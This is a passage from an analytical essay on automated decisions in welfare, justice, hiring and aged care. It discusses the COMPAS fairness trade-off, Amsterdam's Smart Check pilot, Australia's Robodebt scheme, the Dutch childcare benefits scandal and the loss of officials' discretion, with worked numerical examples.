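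*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, identifies one reason a language model can give different answers to identical requests. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two fragments of text are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer then changes too. In one test, 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different answers. After the researchers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were the same.

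Engineers therefore know how to remove this sort of noise, though doing so slows the system. An agency could also ask the model the same question twenty times and take the majority answer, much as it might average the judgments of several experts. But a model that always gives the same answer to the same letter may still treat two tenants differently if they have lost the same income and describe the loss in different words. The agency can check for this by rewording one letter in several ways and counting how often the answer changes.

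### How bias enters a model

A model can learn bias from its data. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of police records. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences a year, but police patrol one more heavily and record 40 offences there and 20 in the other. A model fitted to the records will rate the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous. If the police then send more patrols there, they will record even more crime, and the next model will seem to confirm the earlier rating.

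Deleting race or sex from the data often doesn't help, because other facts can act as proxies for them. Suppose a landlord used to turn away members of an ethnic minority, and 90% of the minority live in the east of the city, compared with 10% of everyone else. A model fitted to the landlord's past decisions will learn to mark down people from the east, even if the data doesn't include ethnicity. It will penalise 90% of the minority and 10% of everyone else.

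Bias can also come from the choice of what to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, describes the best-known case. American hospitals used a commercial program to find patients who would benefit from extra care, such as help from a dedicated nurse. The program didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

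At the same level of illness, however, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients, partly because they had less access to care. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test of those predictions would have found nothing wrong. But because the scores were based on cost, Black patients tended to score lower than equally sick white patients. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the extra help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Ranking patients by health would have raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

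### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores American defendants on how likely they are to commit another crime. *Machine Bias*, published by the newsroom ProPublica in 2016, compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

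Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a score meant roughly the same for everyone. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. A judge needs scores to have this property because otherwise she would have to interpret the same number differently depending on the defendant's race.

Both sides' figures were correct. About 51% of the Black defendants in the data and 39% of the white defendants were arrested again. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that an imperfect tool can't meet both standards when groups differ in this way. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently reached a similar result.

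For example, the tool might assess two groups of 1,000 people, with reoffending rates of 50% and 20%. In each group, it finds 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 120 |
| Harmless people | 500 | 800 |
| Harmless people the tool flags | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
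| Share of harmless people the tool flags | 40% | 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, which is Northpointe's standard. But a harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to get one, which violates ProPublica's. In general, if p is the share of a group who reoffend, s the share of reoffenders the tool finds and v the share of flagged people who reoffend, the share of harmless people it flags is

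p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s.

If s and v are the same for both groups, p alone determines the difference. It disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no false accusations. (A tool that flags nobody also avoids it, but is useless.)

Any adjustment violates some standard. Suppose the tool could find the same 300 reoffenders in the first group while flagging only 50 harmless people, or 10%. Then 86% of the people it flagged there would reoffend, compared with 60% in the second group, so a flag would mean a different risk in each group. Flagging fewer people in the first group could also lower the error rate, but the tool would then find a smaller share of that group's reoffenders. Better prediction narrows the gap in error rates but doesn't close it. If the tool flagged 90% of the reoffenders in each group, and 90% of the people it flagged went on to reoffend,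 it would still flag 10% of harmless people in the first group and 2.5% in the second.

A human judge faces the same conflict, because the result depends only on how many people are in each category, not on how they were chosen. If a judge jailed exactly the people the tool flags, she would jail 40% of the harmless people in one group and 10% in the other. She could avoid the comparison only because people don't usually count a judge's decisions this way.

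The right standard depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to jail, the risk to a harmless person seems to matter most, but if it leads to an offer of help, reaching the people who need it matters more. Both standards also have a problem because the data record arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, the difference in the rates comes partly from policing, and a score can look equally reliable for both groups while overstating the danger from one.

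### Whether a program's bias is easier to correct

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that programs can make discrimination easier to prove and fix. A manager who rejects a Black applicant can invent a reason, or may not know her own, and no one can rerun her decision with only the applicant's race changed. The people who build a model have to choose its data and the outcome it predicts. An investigator can examine those choices, run the model on altered cases and retrain it.

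Mullainathan worked on two studies that illustrate the difference. In a 2004 experiment, he and Marianne Bertrand sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. The experiment showed discrimination across the labour market, but it gave no one a way to change the employers' minds. The hospital study found bias in a single program. The researchers worked with its manufacturer to change the program's target to a combination of predicted cost and predicted health, which cut the bias by 84% on their measure.

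The four authors accept that their argument holds only if somebody keeps the records and lets outsiders see them. A program that nobody examines can stay biased for as long as a human manager can. The formula behind COMPAS was a trade secret, and ProPublica had to obtain the scores and match them to arrest records itself. Rotterdam told the newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

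### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam met that condition unusually well. In 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. A flagged applicant could face demands for bank statements or a home visit. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant and leaving out sex, age and nationality. The city consulted outside experts and gave journalists several versions of the model.

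Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the algorithm's first version that show how much a finding of bias depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
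| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth is worse for Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants merited investigation, so the same conflict arose as with COMPAS. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

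The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The model wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often, while the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. The city might never have found this out without the project.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to cases of applicants with a non-Western nationality if their applications had merited investigation and more weight if they hadn't, and it did the reverse for Western nationalities. On test data, the gap between the two groups almost vanished. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

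In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, the opposite of its original bias. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at identifying which applications deserved investigation. The city stopped the pilot in November, after spending about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

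Lighthouse Reports has a plausible explanation for the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the cut-off was probably too low, which would have been easy to fix. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but some of it may have been due to chance. If 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women, it would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in twelve even if the model treated men and women the same.

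The pilot supports the first half of the argument by Kleinberg and his three co-authors. The city detected the model's bias before the model affected anyone, and detected it again within months of using it. The pilot gives less support to the second half. Correcting the hospital program meant replacing a bad target with a better one. But Amsterdam kept its old target, which was its own staff's view of who merited investigation, and adjusted the weights until one measure was equal across groups. The corrected model became less fair to parents, a group the city hadn't checked.

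Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought no adjustment could make the project acceptable. He asked why the city didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. The computer scientist Hilde Weerts suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026) that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. Both approaches would avoid ranking applicants by how suspicious they seem.

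But the city went back to ranking them with caseworkers, whose own bias against women and Dutch applicants it had just measured. Coglianese and Lai argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022) that officials should ask whether a program works better than people, not whether it is perfect. By that test, the pilot gave Amsterdam no reason to switch to the model but good reason to correct its caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on that bias and has postponed it several times.

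## What happens when decisions are made fast and in great numbers

Amsterdam's model had processed nearly 1,600 applications when the city stopped it. Many benefit systems process more than that in a day. This speed is a large part of their appeal to agencies with long queues, but it also allows a fault to affect hundreds of thousands of people before anyone corrects it.

### The case for speed

A correct decision can come too late to be useful. A family that needs emergency cash in March benefits much less from it in September. An agency whose caseworkers read every claim can decide claims only as fast as they read.

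Automation also saves more money as the number of decisions grows. Suppose a caseworker's time on each claim costs 60, while a program costs 5 million to build and 1 per claim to run. For 100,000 claims, the caseworkers cost 6 million and the program 5.1 million, a saving that barely justifies the effort. For a million claims, the caseworkers cost 60 million and the program 6 million. At that price, a government can afford to help people it would otherwise have ignored. Supporters therefore say critics are wrong to compare the program with a caseworker, because many people would otherwise get no decision at all.

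When the Covid-19 pandemic began, Togo had no register of poor households and no quick way to send officials to interview them. Its emergency cash programme, Novissi, took applications and paid people by mobile phone. To extend the programme to poor rural areas, researchers surveyed several thousand phone users about their living standards and fitted a model that estimated poverty from patterns of phone use. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) found that the model wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the government's other options, which selected people by where they lived. It wrongly excluded 9% to 35% more than the government would have with a full register of households.

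This argument works best for programs that give something out. If Novissi missed a poor farmer, he was no worse off than he would have been without it. But a program that mistakenly demands money back from someone makes them worse off, because without it they would have been left alone.

### Why volume changes mistakes

Suppose 5% of an agency's clerks misread a new rule. They will get about 20,000 of 400,000 claims wrong. If software decides the claims instead, and its programmer has a 5% chance of misreading the rule, the expected number of errors is also 20,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 400,000.

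The clerks' mistakes are easier to notice than the program's, because two neighbours with the same income will get different answers and one of them may complain, whereas the program gives both the same wrong answer. But one correction to the program fixes every later case, while a manager would have to find and retrain each confused clerk. The harm from an automated mistake therefore depends heavily on how long it lasts.

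Volume also affects who has to prove what. A clerk with a doubtful file can call the claimant's employer. An agency that sends thousands of letters a week doesn't have the staff for that, so it is tempted to assume the computer is right unless the claimant shows otherwise.

### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployed people and students according to what they earn in each fortnight. Its tax office instead records the total an employer paid someone over a period of up to a year. The Department of Human Services used to treat a large gap between the two figures as a reason to investigate. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints much of the official inquiry's report, describes how officers reviewed about 20,000 such files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the gap, asked the employer for more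 detailed pay information.

In 2015 the Australian government approved a plan to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three past years, and it later added more years. The plan was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion. After pilots and a manual version, the online system went into full use in September 2016 and sent 20,000 letters a week. Each letter asked the person to confirm or correct the tax office's figure for their income. If they agreed with the figure or didn't reply, the program divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period, which officials called income averaging. The program recorded a debt if the averaged income would have reduced the person's benefit.

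Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work, then loses her job and draws benefit for 13 fortnights with no income. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing and receives the full benefit, say A$500 a fortnight, so she owes nothing. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 for each. If the rules take away 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned above A$100, the program calculates that she should have received only A$50 a fortnight. She then gets a bill for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, plus the scheme's 10% penalty, for a total of A$6,435.

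The yearly figure in her letter is correct, so an honest person would confirm it. But confirming it creates the debt, and the system gave people no warning of this.

Deanna Amato, whose court case forced the government to admit that the robodebt scheme was unlawful, had worked full time for half the tax year and claimed a student benefit for the other half, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Averaging was accurate only for people with steady pay. Among benefit recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income through the year, and the share was no higher than 10% for any group in the data.

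Recipients had to disprove the debts themselves. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, but the letters asked about income from up to five years earlier. Some employers had gone out of business. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would answer online, and many letters went to former recipients at old addresses. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots. At that rate, if the program sent 20,000 letters a week, it would average the incomes of 12,000 people a week. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the pilot should have led officials to expect probably inaccurate debts in 60% of cases. By late January 2017, the online system had produced debts based on averaged income for 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

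Lawyers at the department in charge of welfare policy had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, which required officials to use actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and claimed that officials would calculate payments the same way as before. Once the scheme was running, members of an appeals tribunal cancelled some debts because averaging couldn't prove them. The department corrected those people's debts but kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level rulings, so one person's successful appeal didn't help anyone else. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that an average couldn't show that someone owed money.

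The judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for a debt she says he didn't owe. The government promised to refund what it had collected and paid A$112 million in a first settlement. After an appeal, it agreed to pay another A$475 million, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who want an individual assessment won't start receiving payments until mid-2028. About 125,000 people will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each, and The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the robodebt scheme's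 total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### Michigan and South Africa

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system to detect fraud. The program compared claims with employers' records and sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so a person who had worked for only part of the quarter could appear to have earned wages while claiming benefits. It then sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked. If she didn't answer, the program could find her guilty of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 findings made without any staff involvement and concluded that 93% were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

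Failing to reply is weak evidence that someone owes money, and even weaker evidence that they lied. Robodebt's averaging at least started from a real difference between two figures. MiDAS also made findings about people's intent, which payroll records don't show.

In South Africa, an automated system refused people financial help. The Social Relief of Distress grant, which began in May 2020, pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with no income or other grant. New regulations in 2022 allowed only online applications and relied on automatic checks of bank accounts and government databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the system could treat any bank deposit as income, even a loan or money held for a relative. The number of recipients fell to 5.6 million that year, although the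 government estimated the target group at 18.3 million.

In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in late August 2026. The grant poses a problem for both sides of the argument about scale. It's hard to see how officials could have interviewed even 5.6 million applicants during a pandemic, but one bad definition of income, applied to everyone, could turn away a great many people with no income.

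### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

During the 2010s, the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes the scandal as a prime example of a statistical model being used to pursue money for the state without regard for fair procedure. The official inquiries attribute less of the scandal to the model.

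The tax administration used a predictive model to score applications on how likely they were to contain errors, and staff checked those with the highest scores. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that one of the model's factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which it found unlawful and discriminatory. The model unfairly affected who came under suspicion, but it didn't determine how much a family had to repay.

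Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. As officials read the law, if a family had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that it had paid the last €500 of its own share, the tax administration could demand back the whole €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which prevented them from repaying in affordable instalments.

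A fraud team, not the model, selected some of the families. It stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency. The National Ombudsman reported on one such group, of 232 families, in 2017. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the 2020 report of a parliamentary committee, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), from a second parliamentary inquiry in 2024, also found failures in all three branches of the state.

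The model was partly responsible for the discrimination, but not for most of the financial ruin. Without it, the fraud team would still have stopped payments to whole groups, and a missing receipt would still have cost a family a year's benefit. If the repayment rule had been proportionate, foreign parents would still have faced unfair checks because of the model, but a €500 mistake wouldn't have cost them €10,000.

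### Ten employers with one screening tool

When institutions share a system, a single fault can also cause all of them to reject the same person. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same screening tool, with the same criteria and a 20% error rate, they all reject the same 20% of suitable applicants.

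If suitable applicants each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects one in five of them, they get two wrongful rejections on average. When the employers decide independently, about 89% of suitable applicants get at least one wrongful rejection, but almost all get through somewhere. When the employers share a tool that gives an applicant the same result everywhere, 80% get no rejections and 20% get ten. No employer could see the difference in its own records, because its rejection rate is the same in both cases.

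Real recruiters' mistakes aren't independent, because many recruiters dislike the same things, such as a long gap between jobs. Suppose a quarter of suitable applicants have such a gap, and each employer rejects 65% of them and 5% of the other suitable applicants. The overall error rate is still 20%, and about one suitable applicant in 300 is shut out everywhere. Shared human prejudice therefore shuts many more people out everywhere than independent errors would, but a shared tool can shut out far more still.

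In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman object when an arbitrary reason, such as the layout of a CV, shuts a person out of a large part of the job market. If only one employer rejects people for that reason, they can apply elsewhere, and Creel and Hellman doubt that arbitrariness alone wrongs them. One remedy they consider is to add some randomness to the decisions, so that the same people don't lose every time.

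Employers might reply that a shared tool is worth having if it is more accurate, since a tool that wrongly rejected 2% of suitable applicants would shut out far fewer people than one that rejected 20%. But *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, shows that even the employers can lose. In its model, two firms hire one after the other from the same pool. If they share a ranking, the second firm has to take its second choice. If the second firm makes its own ranking, it usually gets its top choice. Two assessments contain more information than one used twice, so separate rankings can produce better hires overall even if the shared ranking is somewhat more accurate than either. Yet each firm gains by switching to the more accurate ranking, whatever the other does, so both may switch and end up worse off than if they had kept separate rankings.

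It is harder to establish how often this happens in real hiring. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit still in progress when O'Sullivan wrote about it in January 2026, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. The rejections alone can't show whether the software caused them, because employers can set their own criteria.

### The Flash Crash

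Speed causes a different problem when programs react to one another. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 in the afternoon, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the investment firm's program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. In 14 seconds, the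 high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to rise. Meanwhile, shares in a few sound companies had sold for a cent each.

Researchers have disputed how much the large sale contributed, and prosecutors later also blamed a London trader who placed big orders he meant to cancel. Whichever explanation is right, nobody could have worked out what was happening and intervened within 14 seconds. The halt worked because the exchange had decided in advance what would trigger it.

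Benefit agencies have more time than that, but complaints are slow too. If a complaint takes eight weeks to reach someone with the authority to stop a scheme, an agency that sends 20,000 letters a week will have sent 160,000 by then.

### Whether paper files would have allowed the same

Defenders of automation can reply that the benefit scandals were failures of policy. On this view, ministers wanted savings, officials ignored the law, and a department working only on paper could have sent out the same false debt notices.

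There is a lot of evidence for this. Services Australia lists a manual process among the early versions of Robodebt, and it relied on the same tax data. Income averaging was also older than the scheme. *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026) quotes a finding that officers had long used averaging "as a last resort" when a thorough examination of a file hadn't settled the matter. Scott Morrison, who approved the plan as minister and later became prime minister, has an obvious interest in the finding, but it comes from an independent investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that one official intentionally misled another department in 2015 and a second intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four people it investigated,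 including Morrison. In Michigan, even the fraud findings in which staff played some part were wrong about 44% of the time.

But the reply doesn't account for scale. At their old rate of 20,000 files a year, Australian officers would have needed 43 years to review 866,857 cases, but the program sent 20,000 letters a week and needed only 43 weeks. A department with only paper files could have adopted the same unlawful policy, but it would have had to hire thousands of people to carry it out, and the savings depended on not hiring them. Under the older practice, an officer averaged someone's income only after looking for better information, whereas the program did it whenever the person failed to supply an acceptable explanation. The inquiry, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm.

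The reply fails altogether for the ten employers and the Flash Crash. Each employer might have bought a tool as good as its own recruiters, and the investment firm was entitled to sell its contracts. The damage came from many computers making the same decision or reacting to one another, and no single organisation had a bad policy to correct.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needed a change in the law go to Cabinet with the proposal. For automated decisions, it recommended a clear route to review, publication of the rules that programs apply, and a body with the power to audit them. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member, had criticised the legal basis of averaging while the scheme was still running. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms since the commission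 protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes.

Officials could have taken a much simpler precaution in 2016. The last stage of the limited release involved only about 1,000 people, and officials could have picked 20 of the resulting debts at random and checked them against payslips. Even if only one debt in five had been wrong, they would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one error. But the check would have meant ringing employers for pay records, which was the work the scheme was meant to eliminate.

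## What is lost when officials cannot make exceptions

Before Robodebt, an Australian officer who found a gap in someone's income records could hear the person's explanation and drop the matter. Lawyers use the term "discretion" for the authority to depart from a rule or consider something the rule doesn't mention. A program that applies fixed conditions has no discretion. Critics of automation see this as one of its worst drawbacks, while many supporters see it as a benefit because officials can also use discretion to favor their friends.

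### Why rules need exceptions

People who write a rule have ordinary cases in mind. Suppose a 70-year-old widow lives on 11,000 a year, under the 12,000 limit for the heating grant. This year she also receives 2,000 in pension arrears, which the state should have paid her long ago. Her income is now 13,000 and the program refuses her, although the grant exists for people like her. An official with discretion could leave the arrears out. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, and that when one goes wrong in a case its author didn't foresee, a judge should decide as the author would have done.

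Legislators could add a condition about arrears, but they would need one for every other unusual circumstance. Suppose there are 1,000 such circumstances, each affecting one in 20,000 applicants, with no overlap. None seems worth a clause, but together they affect 5% of applicants.

Paul Meehl, who started the debate about formulas and experts, gave the best-known example of a case that calls for an exception. A formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema on a certain night. Anyone who learned that he had just broken his leg would abandon the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data.

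Meehl didn't think the broken-leg example justified overriding formulas freely. A broken leg is a plain fact with an almost certain effect, and he suspected that clinicians saw exceptions far more often than they occurred. Suppose a program decides 95 cases in 100 correctly, and an official corrects four of its five errors. She improves the results only if she wrongly overrides fewer than four of the 95 correct decisions.

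### From caseworkers to system designers

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy as well as carry it out. They have too many cases and too little time, and their rules are often vague or contradictory. Their shortcuts, such as checking only some people's stories, become the policy the public experiences. Lipsky also described how these workers favoured clients who were likely to succeed and relied on stereotypes to cope with their workload.

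*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes how computers changed public agencies, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. Officials first handled people and paper files, then typed facts into screens that structured the decision, and eventually computers processed most cases without a caseworker. Discretion moved to the people who designed the systems. Someone still has to decide whether "income" includes arrears, but instead of a caseworker deciding for one applicant, a designer decides for all of them without meeting any.

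Software can also fail to keep up with the law. In 2022 Australia changed its law so that officials could consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling payments, but the software went on cancelling some payments automatically, without any official exercising that discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* investigated whether these cancellations were lawful.

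### Australia's aged-care algorithm

Since November 2025, Australia has used an algorithm to set how much publicly funded help older people get at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. The algorithm then applies conditions from the Aged Care Rules and assigns one of eight funding levels, as The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* explains. The levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A one-level mistake changes a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue.

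The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's internal papers, *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), describe three layers in the funding algorithm. The first grades what a person can do, the second grades how well existing help meets their needs, and the third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of people with similar abilities. The third layer uses regression equations, which the published rules leave out, and can allow only for complications that its designers anticipated.

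Early guidance promised assessors a way to override the assessment tool's result, but the department withdrew it before the tool went live, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The November 2025 manual told assessors to accept the algorithm's level if they recommended continuing help at home, and to override it only if they recommended something else, such as end-of-life or residential care. An assessor who thinks someone needs level 4 can't change a result of level 3. The department says in its prepared answers that assessors still use clinical judgment when they fill in the assessment.

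The consultants Taylor Fry reviewed data from a 2023 trial of 22,002 assessments. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it determine funding. They also took into account that a person might still make the final decision, and didn't examine whether the system would work well enough without one.

By about June 2026, people had made 989 requests for review, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. Liao reports that the department had finalised 606 of them. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59% of the 224 it ruled on. Most of the other finalised requests were withdrawn or had no legal standing.

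These figures don't measure the algorithm's error rate, because people with the worst results are the most likely to complain. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If it kept up that pace, fewer than one assessment in 100 led to a request for review. But a frail person who doesn't know how the algorithm reached its result may not ask for one even when the result is wrong.

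### Motor neurone disease and the limits of patching

Motor neurone disease can leave a person unable to walk, speak or swallow within a few years, and sometimes much sooner. In aged care, the diagnosis is an example of a "broken leg", a decisive fact that a formula leaves out, because an assessor who knows it knows that today's answers will soon be out of date. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a mother with a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs. The system gave her a wait of ten to eleven months. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that many people who asked for a new assessment because their health had declined received a lower level of support.

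In June 2026 the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. The pathway helps everyone with the diagnosis, including those whose assessors wouldn't have made an exception. But creating it took seven months, hundreds of complaints and a charity that could campaign for them, which people with a rarer disease may not have.

Assessors who cannot override a result can still change the answers they enter. An assessor who thinks a result is too low might record that a man needs help in the shower, even though he manages alone on most days. An override would leave her reason on file for others to check, but an altered answer looks like any other answer and corrupts the data the department uses to refine the algorithm.

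The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, reported on the system on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had administered it unreasonably. He recommended a law to let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports him as saying that many results were inappropriate. But his investigation didn't test whether the results were clinically correct, so nobody yet knows how common the errors are.

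The opposition senator Anne Ruston had already introduced a bill to let assessors vary the algorithm's result. It passed the Senate but not the lower house, according to iTnews. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that a Senate committee has also called for such a law. The government has offered less. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

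### A law that lets computers exercise discretion

In aged care, Australia replaced the assessor's discretion with fixed criteria. For disability support, it kept the discretion but allowed a computer to exercise it. In August 2026, Parliament passed a bill (NDIS, 2026) to change the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. The bill allows computers to make "evaluative determinations". According to its explanatory memorandum, as quoted by iTnews, the term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment and forming a state of mind.

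The new law may refer to a state of mind because Australian statutes often give a power to an official who "is satisfied" that something is true. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), most of the judges held that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. The new law avoids that objection by letting a computer's output count as a decision.

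Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objects that the law allows automation of decisions that would ordinarily require human judgement, and that it makes the results harder to review. It is unclear how far the disability agency will use this power. In December 2025 it promised that trained staff would always be the ones to approve people's plans. Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS* says the Guardian had reported earlier that month on an internal briefing, which suggested staff would be unable to amend the plans. These accounts could both be true, because staff might have the power to approve a plan but not to change it.

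New Zealand's government introduced a bill in May 2026 that would permit automated decisions on any benefit. The opposition Green Party's *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people’s survival* (2026) argues that a computer can't weigh up "whether the rules even fit the situation in front of it". That was true of all earlier benefits software but is less obviously true of a language model.

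### Deciding, choosing and judging

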